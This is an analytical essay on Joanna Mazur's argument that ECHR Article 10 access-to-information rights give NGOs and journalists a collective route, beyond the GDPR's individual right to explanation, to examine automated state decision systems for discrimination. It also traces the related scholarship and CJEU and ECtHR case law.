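# Joanna Mazur on Access to Information as a Collective Alternative to the GDPR's Right to Explanation

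## The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the dispute over a right to explanation

The Polish legal scholar Joanna Mazur (2018), in *Right to Access Information as a Collective-Based Approach*, asked how the public could find out whether the automated systems that states use discriminate against groups of people. She proposed using the right to access information as an alternative to the "right to explanation". The latter is a disputed name for what a person may learn about an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. By then, lawyers had been arguing for two years over whether it contained such a right.

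### What the regulation provides

An automated decision is one a computer system makes about a person, such as the refusal of an online credit application. The GDPR gives rights to the "data subject", the person whose personal data someone processes, and places duties on the "controller", the company or authority that decides why and how to process the data.

Article 13 requires the controller to notify people when it collects data from them directly, and Article 14 requires the same when it obtains the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets data subjects request information themselves. Under the same wording in all three articles, a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 must disclose that it does so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the data subject.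 Most of the dispute is about the phrase on logic.

Article 22 gives a data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. This includes profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her health, performance at work or reliability. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, which the regulation does not list. For example, if a statute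 authorised a welfare office to score claimants automatically, their safeguards would depend on that statute.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. In the GDPR, only Recital 71 does. It repeats the three safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, in which the legislators set out their reasons. They are not binding, so Recital 71 does not settle whether the right exists. The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in 1989 that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

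### The right announced and denied

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, then at Oxford, wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They knew that the recitals are not law, and they combined the safeguards required under Article 22 with the meaningful information about logic required under Articles 13 and 14. They did not develop the argument at length, but it has an obvious appeal, because a person who is entitled to contest a decision but cannot learn the grounds for it has very little basis for a challenge.

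Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, from the same university, replied in 2017 with *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They objected that people were using the word "explanation" for different things. An explanation of "system functionality" covers a system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences. An explanation of a "specific decision" covers the reasons and circumstances behind one person's result. They also distinguished explanations that a controller gives before a decision (*ex ante*) from those it gives afterwards (*ex post*).

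Wachter and her co-authors use credit scoring as their example. Before a company scores an applicant, it can describe its system to her, including the types of data and the features it considers, the categories in its decision tree, and how lenders may use the score to set an interest rate. It cannot yet explain her own result, because she has none. They allow one exception. If the model is simple or linear and the company discloses all of it, the applicant can in principle predict her result. Once the score exists, the company can also tell her what she scored, which of her data it considered and how much each item weighed. Most people who spoke of a right to explanation had in mind this kind of account, given after a specific decision.

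Wachter and colleagues found no legal basis for a right to explanation. Article 22(3) clearly lists the minimum safeguards, and an explanation is not among them, so in their view there is no ambiguity for Recital 71 to resolve. They also thought the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed adding one to the article itself, where it would have bound controllers. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred to put it in a recital, and its version prevailed. Wachter and colleagues also argued that it would be unfair for a regulator to fine a company for neglecting a duty that no binding text states.

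This is strong evidence about Article 22 but weaker evidence about Articles 13 to 15, because Parliament's failed amendment did not concern the phrase "logic involved". For Articles 13 and 14, Wachter and her co-authors argued from timing. The controller notifies people when it collects their data, before any decision, and can explain only the system at that stage. They acknowledged that this argument fails for Article 15, since a person can also ask for access after a decision, so they relied on the wording instead. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to consequences that the controller intends. They also argued that the legislators could have used the language of Recital 71 if they had wanted Article 15 to cover decisions already reached.

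Wachter and colleagues conceded that wording alone could not settle the point, so they turned to the law that the GDPR replaced, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. It already gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing, but that right had delivered little. In France and the United Kingdom, controllers had to name the factors they considered but could generally keep the exact weights secret. German legislators had enacted a separate right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable decision explained, which would have been unnecessary if "logic involved" already meant that. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights and the reference groups with which it compared people. The court also held that SCHUFA had made no automated decision, because a person took the final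 one. Wachter and colleagues saw this as a loophole that might let a controller escape the rules by giving a person a nominal part in the process. In 2016 Austria's data protection authority found that one system had made no automated decision about an individual, since its criteria described a peer group.

From this they concluded that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed" that automated decisions take place and how the system works in general. The conclusion was reasonable as a forecast but incomplete as an argument about what the new law meant, because national practice had varied, the Austrian decisions partly contradicted each other, and few courts anywhere had ruled on the question.

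### Meaningful to whom, and for what

Later in 2017, Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that both Oxford papers had neglected the most relevant words in the regulation. They argued that, on a plain reading, a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation. They regarded the "right to be informed" as a right to one particular type of explanation under another name. To that extent the dispute was about terminology, and the remaining disagreement was over how much the controller has to disclose.

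Selbst and Powles argued that the information has to mean something to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, and that the test is what she can do with it. At a minimum, it must let her use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. If she suspects discrimination, for example, she needs to understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a claim. They granted that explanation also has value in itself, as part of a person's autonomy, but they did not want to base the legal test on that value. Autonomy is hard to measure, and they expected it to carry little weight against concrete interests such as trade secrecy.

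They also wanted the right to explanation to remain flexible. Requiring every explanation to name the principal factors might prevent the use of complex but useful systems, such as neural networks, even where the controller could explain them in some other way. For the same reason, they rejected a strict distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, and between explanations given before and after a decision.

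The separation weakens when a model is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Someone who knows how such a model works and what data it holds about her can work out her own result, so a full explanation of the system also explains each case. Wachter and colleagues partly concede this by making an exception for simple, fully disclosed models. But the disclosure has to be complete. A list of factors without weights, which is about what controllers had to provide under the old directive, would not let anyone reconstruct a score. With a very large model, even complete disclosure would not help most people understand their results.

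Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, asked whether an explanation was worth pursuing. They found the law restrictive, unclear and even paradoxical about when anyone could demand one. They also doubted that the explanations computer scientists could produce would match what lawyers meant by meaningful information. The quality of such an explanation depends on the kind a person wants, the number of variables and who is asking. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people rely on a right that gives them little practical help, and they looked for better tools elsewhere in the GDPR: the rights to erase data and to move them to another service, privacy by design, certification, and the impact assessments that controllers must carry out before risky processing.

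They did see promise in what they called subject-centric explanations, which explore the part of a model around one person's data, for instance by asking how the output would change if her income were slightly higher. A model-centric explanation describes the whole system instead. Mazur adopted this second term and defined it to include all the factors in a system, their weights and its method of assessing results. Her definition is close to "system functionality", but Wachter and her co-authors treated the weighting of features as part of explaining a specific decision. Mazur therefore wanted access to more than the general description that they thought the GDPR guaranteed.

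### The answer of the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a phone contract costing 10 euros a month with CK, an Austrian customer. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret relieved it of disclosing more than it already had. It had disclosed little, telling CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score.

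In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had infringed Article 15. CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the council declined, saying the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine what information the company owed her. A court-appointed expert said the company should disclose the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also said the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit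 standing, while the profile that led to her being refused the contract showed the opposite.

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had made the refusal. This was no longer an obstacle by the time the Court of Justice ruled. In December 2023, in another case about SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. That closed much of the loophole that the German ruling of 2014 had left open for credit agencies.

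The judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also had an opinion from Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), whose role is to advise the court before it rules. He cited both Oxford papers and the replies by Selbst and Powles and by Edwards and Veale, and took the functional reading of "meaningful information" from Selbst and Powles. He concluded that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result.

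The CJEU adopted that sentence almost word for word. It first compared the GDPR's language versions. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in some languages and importance in others, and in English and German it can also suggest intelligibility. The judges treated these senses as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that mean "procedure" and "principles", which led to the judges' central requirement that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The judges also relied on the purpose of the explanation, since people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly use their right under Article 22(3) to express a view on it or contest it.

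Selbst and Powles were therefore correct on the main question and about the source of the right, which the court found in the words of Article 15. Goodman and Flaxman were right about the outcome but only roughly right about its legal basis. Wachter and her co-authors had rejected any link between the duty to notify people about logic and the right to contest a decision, but the court treated the two as parts of one scheme. They were correct that Recital 71 could not create a right by itself. The judges used it to interpret Article 15, which is the proper function of a recital. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the judgment as recognising a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and asks what this leaves for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which contains its own right to explanation.

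The court was more cautious about what an explanation must contain, and the sceptics fared better on this point. A controller does not meet its duty by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. Nor does complexity excuse it from giving an explanation. The data subject must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Richard de la Tour had gone further, wanting controllers to describe the weighting of their criteria and to give enough information for the person to verify that the method really led to the result. The court did not impose either requirement in those terms, though Dun & Bradstreet did have to explain how it had obtained the "actual" profile,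 which differed so much from what it had told CK.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The national court may accept this kind of explanation, but companies have no general duty to provide it. It resembles the subject-centric explanations that Edwards and Veale favoured. It would suit someone who wants to know whether her address counted against her, but it would not tell her how the system treats other people.

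Trade secrets had been the main limit on access under the old directive, and the CJEU changed the procedure for claiming them. A controller that believes the information contains a trade secret, or personal data about third parties, must give it to the supervisory authority or the court. That body, rather than the controller, now weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule because a member state may not decide the outcome of the balancing in advance, although the authority or court may still refuse access in a particular case to protect a secret.

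Edwards and Veale doubted the usefulness of a right to explanation, and the court did not have to rule on that question. CK's experience gives their doubts some support. Her case concerned a contract worth 10 euros a month. More than five years after an Austrian court found in her favour, she had obtained a definition of the explanation the company owed her, but her case went back to Vienna, where judges still had to apply it.

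## Why Mazur finds an individual right insufficient

CK may yet learn why an automated assessment rated her a bad risk, but even a perfect explanation would concern only her. Mazur was interested in systems that treat one group of people worse than another, and she doubted that anyone could detect this from explanations given to one person at a time.

### Where the discrimination comes from

Mazur traces discrimination in automated systems to their data and to the choice of variables. If officials treated a minority harshly for years, a system built on their records repeats that treatment. For this reason she calls automated decision-making "resistant to social changes". Choosing variables requires judgement, because a program has to generalise and its designers must decide which facts count. Her example is a crime-prevention system that treats a postcode as a sign of risk. Where people of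 colour live mostly in certain districts, the postcode partly stands in for ethnicity, even if the system holds no data on ethnicity. She notes that the two causes usually occur together.

She raises two doubts about this, that officials and companies sorted people into groups long before they had computers, and that it may be too early to blame a technology that is still developing. She answers that digital sorting is harder to see because states and companies may conceal it, intellectual property law and trade secrets shield it, and many people lack the technical knowledge to understand it.

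Mazur calls the discriminatory potential "inherent", which goes further than her evidence. She relies largely on books and investigations about particular American systems, such as Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, and these cannot establish that every system discriminates. But her proposal requires only that some systems may discriminate and that outsiders cannot tell which.

### What Article 22 leaves out

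Mazur first objects that Article 22 of the GDPR controls the decision and not the processing. A state may build and run a discriminatory system, and the article takes effect only once someone has received a decision. This describes Article 22 fairly, but other parts of the regulation apply earlier, including the duty to notify people and the right in Article 21 to object to some kinds of processing. The Court of Justice also strengthened Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), where it read the article as a prohibition in principle, which binds the controller even if nobody invokes it.

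The word "solely" troubled Mazur more because it excludes decisions that are only mostly automated. Citing Wachter and her co-authors, she noted that legislators had dropped the word "predominantly" from an earlier draft. She feared that this exclusion might leave the individual's right without any real effect. The ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* that a score can itself be an automated decision resolves much of this concern. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which gave her only a general outline of its method. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court replied that this reading would leave a gap in her protection, since SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the bank would generally not have the information to give one.

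The ruling should also cover an official who nearly always follows a score. The EU's data protection authorities had already advised in February 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. But Mazur's objection still holds when an official really weighs the score against other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's newer AI Act goes further, letting a person ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not solely automated. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which this year's amendments left unchanged, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for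 classifying systems in fields such as public benefits as high-risk, so claimants may find the right hard to use before then. The right also belongs to the person affected by the decision, so an NGO cannot invoke it for itself.

Mazur also finds the phrase "similarly significantly affects" vague. The same decision may matter much more to a poor person than to a wealthy one, and the wording leaves the assessment to someone's discretion. This is a reasonable complaint about online advertising or shopping, but it is less relevant to the field she chose. When a state refuses someone a benefit, the decision has legal effects, so there is no need to assess whether its impact is similarly significant.

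The exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and consent seemed to Mazur so wide that Article 22 could hardly threaten common practice. The private and public sectors also tend to rely on different exceptions. Consent matters most online, but according to the GDPR's recitals it is doubtful that people can consent freely to processing by a public authority, so a state is more likely to rely on a statute. An exception lifts the ban on automated decisions, but it does not by itself remove the duty in Articles 13 to 15 to give information about the logic involved.

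In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, the proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until Parliament has settled its own. For now, Articles 15 and 22 remain as adopted in 2016.

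On trade secrets, Mazur quotes Recital 63, under which the right of access should not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets and software copyright. She does not quote the next sentence, under which these considerations should not lead to a refusal of all information. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the controller no longer makes the final decision on what stays secret.

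### A correct explanation for everyone

Mazur's remaining objection is that the GDPR gives these rights to individuals. It is also the most important one, because later court judgments could fix every other defect without affecting it. She asks, "What if 'I' is also a 'we'?" A decision about one claimant may reflect how the system treats everyone like them, but the GDPR doesn't let the claimant see how the others were treated.

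Part of the difficulty is how profiling works. A company or authority collects data on many individuals to find out what members of a group have in common, then uses this to infer what it does not know about one member. Mazur calls this a feedback loop. She borrows the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's term "non-distributive group profile" for a profile that fits a group as a whole but not every person in it. For example, people with short employment records may take longer on average to find work, but one of them might already have a job offer. The system may classify him by the average because it ignores the facts that set him apart.

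Suppose a state requires a score of 50 points for a benefit, and 9,000 of its own nationals and 1,000 citizens of other EU countries apply. One rule deducts 20 points from anyone who has paid into the national insurance scheme for less than five years. The rule doesn't mention nationality, but it lowers the scores of 10% of the nationals and 60% of the other EU citizens, because many of the latter arrived recently. Assume for simplicity that all these applicants fall below 50 points and nobody else does.

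| | Applicants | Scores lowered, benefit refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationals | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Other EU citizens | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |

Each of the 1,500 asks why. The office replies, truthfully, that the applicant had contributed for three years, that she lost 20 points under the rule, and that she would have received the benefit with two more years of contributions. This is a good explanation because it gives the data and the rule and describes what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. But no applicant learns from her letter that other EU citizens lose points six times as often as nationals. Even if all the refused applicants compared letters, they would find that three in five of them were nationals, and they might conclude that the rule did not particularly disadvantage foreigners.

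The focus on nationality comes from Mazur, who suggests checking whether a state's system treats its own citizens and those of other member states unequally. EU law bans nationality discrimination across its whole scope, but it bans discrimination on other grounds only in certain fields, such as employment. A neutral rule with such uneven effects may count as indirect discrimination, and the state would have to justify it, but someone has to know the two rates before they can demand a justification.

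The example also shows that her own remedy is limited, because investigators with access to the system still need data about the people it scores. An NGO that obtained the model-centric explanation she wants would see the five-year rule and might well suspect its effect on migrants, but it could not calculate the 10% and 60% figures from the rule alone. It would also need data on how long applicants of each nationality had paid in, or the results themselves.

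Mazur calls her alternative "collective-based" and gives the term two elements. The first is the special role that the European Court of Human Rights recognises for media and NGOs in obtaining information, and the second is an explanation of the system instead of the particular decision. She does not mean a class action or a right that a minority holds as a group. The two elements are independent, since an NGO could help one person obtain an explanation of her own case, and one person could ask how a whole system works.

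Edwards and Veale (2018) had reached a similar conclusion in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, from which Mazur takes the term "model-centric". They argued that individual rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average data subject. They proposed broader remedies than hers, including judicial review, repositories of models, and agencies that would act for users to influence how controllers design their systems.

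### Which explanation the GDPR promises

Mazur cites Goodman and Flaxman as arguing that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and Wachter and her co-authors as arguing that it does not, but she does not fully side with either. She does not cite Selbst and Powles, whose reply had appeared the year before. Mazur accepts that "logic involved" could technically cover the whole system as well as the single decision, but thinks the regulation's approach points to the single decision, so the information should mainly help a person understand why they received their result. She thinks the commercial value of the software makes this narrower reading more likely.

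Wachter and her co-authors had instead read the same articles as promising only a general account of how the system functions. Both critics think the GDPR gives too little, but Wachter and her co-authors want an explanation of the decision, while Mazur wants one of the system. Mazur's forecast proved more accurate, since the Court of Justice tied the explanation to the person's own data in CK's case.

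Selbst and Powles argued that the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. The invented letters support this, since each explains part of the system by disclosing the five-year rule. Their argument weakens the second element of Mazur's term "collective-based", but not the first, because only a data subject can make a request under Article 15, however much the answer reveals. A journalist who has never applied for the benefit has no data in the system to request.

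Mazur uses *YS* (2014), a judgment of the Court of Justice under the old Data Protection Directive, to show how little a right based on personal data covers. An applicant for a Dutch residence permit had asked to see the minute, an internal document in which a case officer records the applicant's details and gives a legal analysis of them. The Court held that the details were personal data, even where they appeared within the analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. Mazur argues by analogy that a person may obtain the data used in an automated decision and the decision itself, but not the reasoning that connects them.

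The analogy with *YS* has two weaknesses. *YS* concerned access to personal data, whereas Article 15 separately requires information about the logic of an automated decision, which need not be personal data. By the time Mazur wrote, the Court had also interpreted personal data more broadly, holding in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A score that assesses a claimant is more like those comments than like an analysis of immigration law.

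Another passage in *YS* supports her argument better, although she does not use it. The Court reasoned that giving the applicant the legal analysis would not protect his privacy but would in effect create a right of access to administrative documents, which the directive did not provide. This is close to her own conclusion that anyone who wants to examine the state's reasoning has to look outside data protection law.

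### Impact assessments and actions by associations

The GDPR does contain two provisions that go beyond individual cases. Article 35 requires a controller to assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which would include a benefits score like the invented one. The controller is supposed to consider all the applicants together, before the system makes any decisions. Mazur objects that the assessment is not addressed to the public and gives users no control over it. The article does tell controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", but it lets the controller decide when that is and does not require publication. Her objection therefore stands, since a thorough assessment might well find the gap between 10% and 60% and the applicants might never hear of it.

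Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a data subject authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to act without authorisation. Mazur gives three reasons why this falls short. An organisation can enforce only the rights that the GDPR grants, with all their limits. Each member state decides whether an organisation can challenge a system in the abstract. The organisation must also be active in data protection, which might exclude a group that works on poverty or migration, for example.

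The Court of Justice has since answered part of this in two judgments, both from a case that a German federation of consumer organisations brought against Meta over the information it gave users of free games on Facebook. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court held that national law may allow such an association to sue without a mandate and without identifying a particular person whose rights the company had infringed, and that identifying a category of affected people can be enough. It also accepted that a consumer association can meet the conditions of Article 80, so the requirement of activity in data protection is less strict than Mazur feared. In the second judgment (C-757/22, 2024), it held that an association may sue over a failure to inform people properly about why their data is processed and who receives it.

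By the same reasoning, an association could probably sue an authority that told claimants nothing about the logic of its score. The association would not have to wait for a claimant to come forward, and a win would benefit all claimants. But the suit would enforce the authority's duty to inform claimants, and Article 80 gives the association no right to demand the system's rules and results for its own analysis. The association would also need a national law like Germany's, since Article 80(2) remains optional for member states.

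### Pooling individual requests

Another reply is that people can use individual rights together. Asghari, Mahieu and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, tested this in the year Mazur published. They worked with a group of citizens who sent over a hundred requests for their personal data to different organisations and shared the replies. The researchers analysed the replies and asked the participants what they thought of them. Many organisations did not comply with the law, and the quality of the answers varied widely. The participants did not find the requests an effective way to learn what happened to their data.

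Comparing several replies to similar requests was more useful, because participants could judge whether an answer was poor by the standard of the others and whether the practices it revealed were lawful. Asghari and colleagues also argued that requests made together shift some power from organisations to citizens. Their results support Mazur's view that a lone request is weak, but also suggest that the remedy may lie within data protection law, where she had not looked for it. However, the study dealt with access to personal data in general and did not test whether pooled requests can uncover discrimination by an automated system.

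In *Recognising and Enabling the Collective Dimension of the GDPR*, a submission to the European Commission's review of the regulation, Mahieu and Ausloos (2020) argued that organisations know so much more than individuals that the GDPR's transparency rules can work only through collective use. They attached a long list of real examples. A companion article, *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* (2020), argued that such use was neither acknowledged nor properly enforced. Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that Uber drivers have since used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

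In the invented case, pooling could work. If 100 nationals and 100 other EU citizens, chosen at random from all applicants, requested their data, about 10 of the nationals and 60 of the others would find the deduction, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. But a random sample would be hard to assemble. People who have received the benefit have little reason to ask, and if a campaign attracted only refused applicants, every reply from both groups would show the deduction. The organisers would need a list of applicants, which only the benefits office has.

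The Digital Omnibus could make such campaigns harder. According to EDRi, the Commission's proposal would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, because they do not exclusively serve data protection. This might include requests made to look for discrimination or to gather evidence for a pay dispute. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), is milder on repeated requests, which would not automatically count as excessive but may indicate an intention to abuse the right. Whatever the final wording, an NGO that wants to examine a benefits score through Article 15 will still have to find claimants willing to make requests.

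## Mazur's alternative under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Under Mazur's alternative, a journalist or an NGO would ask the authority for the system's rules in their own name, without needing to find claimants. They would rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, is a Council of Europe court, separate from the EU's Court of Justice. Its case law is still relevant to EU law, because Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the same words about information as Article 10, and the Charter gives shared rights the meaning they have under the Convention.

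Mazur argues that the ECtHR now recognises, under certain conditions, a right of access to state-held information, and that an algorithm is information about how the state makes decisions. Media and NGOs may therefore request access to the algorithm so they can inform the public, and a state that refuses must justify the refusal under Article 10(2).

### How the ECtHR came to recognise a right of access

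Article 10 includes the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas" without interference by public authority. It does not mention a freedom to seek information, although the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. The first draft of the Convention, in February 1950, contained the word "seek", but later drafts did not, and there is no record of why it was removed.

For decades the ECtHR read Article 10 narrowly. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) it held that a state must not stop people from receiving information that others are willing to give them, but need not give a person access to a register that lists them. The applicants in *Guerra v. Italy* (1998) lived near a chemical factory and had not learned about its risks. The court added that Article 10 did not oblige the state, in such circumstances, to collect and spread information on its own initiative. On this reading,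 a benefits office that does not disclose its scoring rules does not interfere with anyone's rights under Article 10.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ECtHR first applied Article 10 to a refusal of access to administrative documents in *Sdružení Jihočeské Matky c. République tchèque* (2006). The applicant ("South Bohemian Mothers") was an association of people living near Temelín, a Soviet-designed nuclear power station that its operator was completing with American technology. In 2000 the association asked for the original plans of an auxiliary building so that it could compare them with the proposed changes. The authorities refused, citing the builder's trade secrets and contracts and the risk of terrorist attacks. The court accepted that the refusal interfered with the association's right to receive information, but found the interference justified and rejected the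 complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

Three years later, an applicant won in *Társaság a Szabadságjogokért v. Hungary* (2009). The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, an NGO active in drug policy, had asked Hungary's Constitutional Court for an MP's complaint challenging changes to the law on drug offences. The Constitutional Court refused without consulting the MP. An appeal court later held that the complaint contained his personal data, although the NGO was willing to accept a copy without them. The ECtHR described the NGO as a "social watchdog" that deserved protection similar to that of the press, and held that the Constitutional Court's monopoly on the information amounted to a form of censorship.

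The wording of Article 10 forbids the state to interfere with expression but does not require it to help. When the state has a monopoly on a document, however, withholding it can prevent a public debate from starting, so the refusal may count as interference. The Hungarian case did little to test this reasoning, because the government accepted that it had interfered with the NGO's rights.

*Österreichische Vereinigung zur Erhaltung, Stärkung und Schaffung v. Austria* (2013) involved a much larger request. An association that studied transfers of farm and forest land wanted anonymised copies of every decision the Tyrol land commission had issued since January 2000, several hundred of them, and offered to pay the costs. The commission said it lacked the time and staff. It also argued that its decisions were not "information" under Tyrolean law, because they contained legal conclusions and supplying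 them would be like giving legal advice. The ECtHR declined to impose a general duty to publish or supply all such decisions, but found a complete refusal disproportionate. The commission had caused much of the work itself by never publishing its decisions, and its counterparts in the other Austrian regions had sent the association anonymised copies without particular difficulty. Judge Erik Møse dissented because the commission would have had to collect and anonymise the decisions first.

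The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, clarified the law in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights NGO, suspected that the police kept appointing the same lawyers as public defenders, and that lawyers who depended on the police for work would be reluctant to challenge police investigations. The Committee asked police departments across the country for the lawyers' names and how many times each had been appointed. Most complied, some only after losing in court, but two refused because they regarded the names as personal data.

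The British government intervened to argue that the drafters had left out "seek" deliberately and that European states had no consensus on a right of access. The judges found the drafting history inconclusive. They pointed out that all but one of the 31 states surveyed had a statutory right of access, and that every Convention state had ratified the UN's civil rights covenant, which protects the freedom to seek information. By fifteen votes to two, they held that Hungary had violated Article 10.

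Article 10 does not give a general right of access to information, but a right may arise if a final court order requires disclosure or if access is instrumental to the applicant's freedom of expression. Pentney (2024), in *The right of access to 'reliable' information under Article 10 ECHR*, divides the history of this right into outright denial, hesitant recognition and recognition. Mazur reads the 2006 decision as having already made access the rule, under certain conditions, and restrictions the exception. This reading is too generous, because even after 2016 applicants must show that their request falls within Article 10 before the state has to justify its refusal.

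### Applying the four criteria

The Grand Chamber set out four criteria for deciding whether a refusal interferes with freedom of expression:

1. The applicant must want the information in order to inform others, and must need it for that purpose.
2. The information must generally be of public interest, for instance because it shows how authorities conduct public affairs.
3. It is important whether the applicant acts as a public watchdog.
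4. It is also important whether the information is "ready and available".

Mazur presents all four as conditions, which is slightly too strict, since the judges called only the purpose of the request a prerequisite.

Suppose an NGO wants to check the invented benefits office for nationality discrimination, as in Mazur's example. If it plans to publish its findings, its purpose qualifies under Article 10, unlike that of a refused claimant who only wants to understand his own letter. The office might reply that the NGO could write about migrants and benefits without seeing the rules. Hungary similarly argued that anonymous extracts would have been enough for the Helsinki Committee, but the judges thought the Committee probably could not have produced verifiable results without names.

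The ECtHR was fairly generous about the purpose of a request in a later Croatian case, in which the applicant wanted classified documents for a book on the creation of the Croatian state. According to the Council of Europe, it was not strictly relevant whether the documents were crucial to the book, and it was enough that he wanted to give his readers a full and detailed chronology.

The public interest requirement should be easy to meet, because the term covers matters that affect citizens' well-being or may cause considerable controversy. Mazur suggests social benefits, public insurance, education and health services as examples. But she writes that, under the Convention, the request would have to concern possible discrimination in an area that another Convention right covers. In the few countries that have ratified Protocol 12, an additional treaty on discrimination, it could also concern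 rights under national law.

This restriction comes from the Convention's rules on discrimination and has no basis in the cases on access. The Austrian association won because preserving farmland and limiting second homes were subjects of general interest, and it did not have to show that anyone had suffered discrimination. An NGO could therefore ask for the scoring rules before it had evidence of unequal treatment, when it would need them most.

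The watchdog criterion favours the applicants Mazur has in mind. She regards media and NGOs as representatives of civil society, whose actions should achieve more than those of individuals. Specialised NGOs and well-informed journalists can also supply the technical knowledge that most claimants lack. But the ECtHR protects watchdogs because they inform the public, not because they represent the people a system has harmed. An NGO can act without a mandate from those people, but they do not choose it, and it may ignore groups that do not interest it. The Grand Chamber also extended strong protection to academic researchers and authors, and accepted that bloggers and popular users of social media may act as watchdogs, so the range of possible applicants is wider than the media and NGOs Mazur considers.

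### The algorithm as information

Whether the information is ready and available depends on what the NGO asks for. Mazur wants to "disenchant" algorithms and view them simply as information. In mathematics, an algorithm is a chain of commands that leads to a result, and in everyday speech the word usually means a particular program. In both senses it connects data with results, so it is information about how someone has organised a process and which variables count. Since the state already uses the algorithm, she regards it as ready and available.

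The legal part of this step is fairly easy. The Grand Chamber spoke broadly of "information, data or documents", and Tyrol's narrow definition of information did not justify its refusal. How useful access would be in practice depends on the system. In a points system like the benefits office's, the program contains the five-year rule and the deduction, so anyone who can read it learns almost everything that Mazur wants from a model-centric explanation. If a system learned from past cases, its weights may be many thousands of numbers. The state could disclose these too, but a journalist could not tell from them why foreigners receive lower scores.

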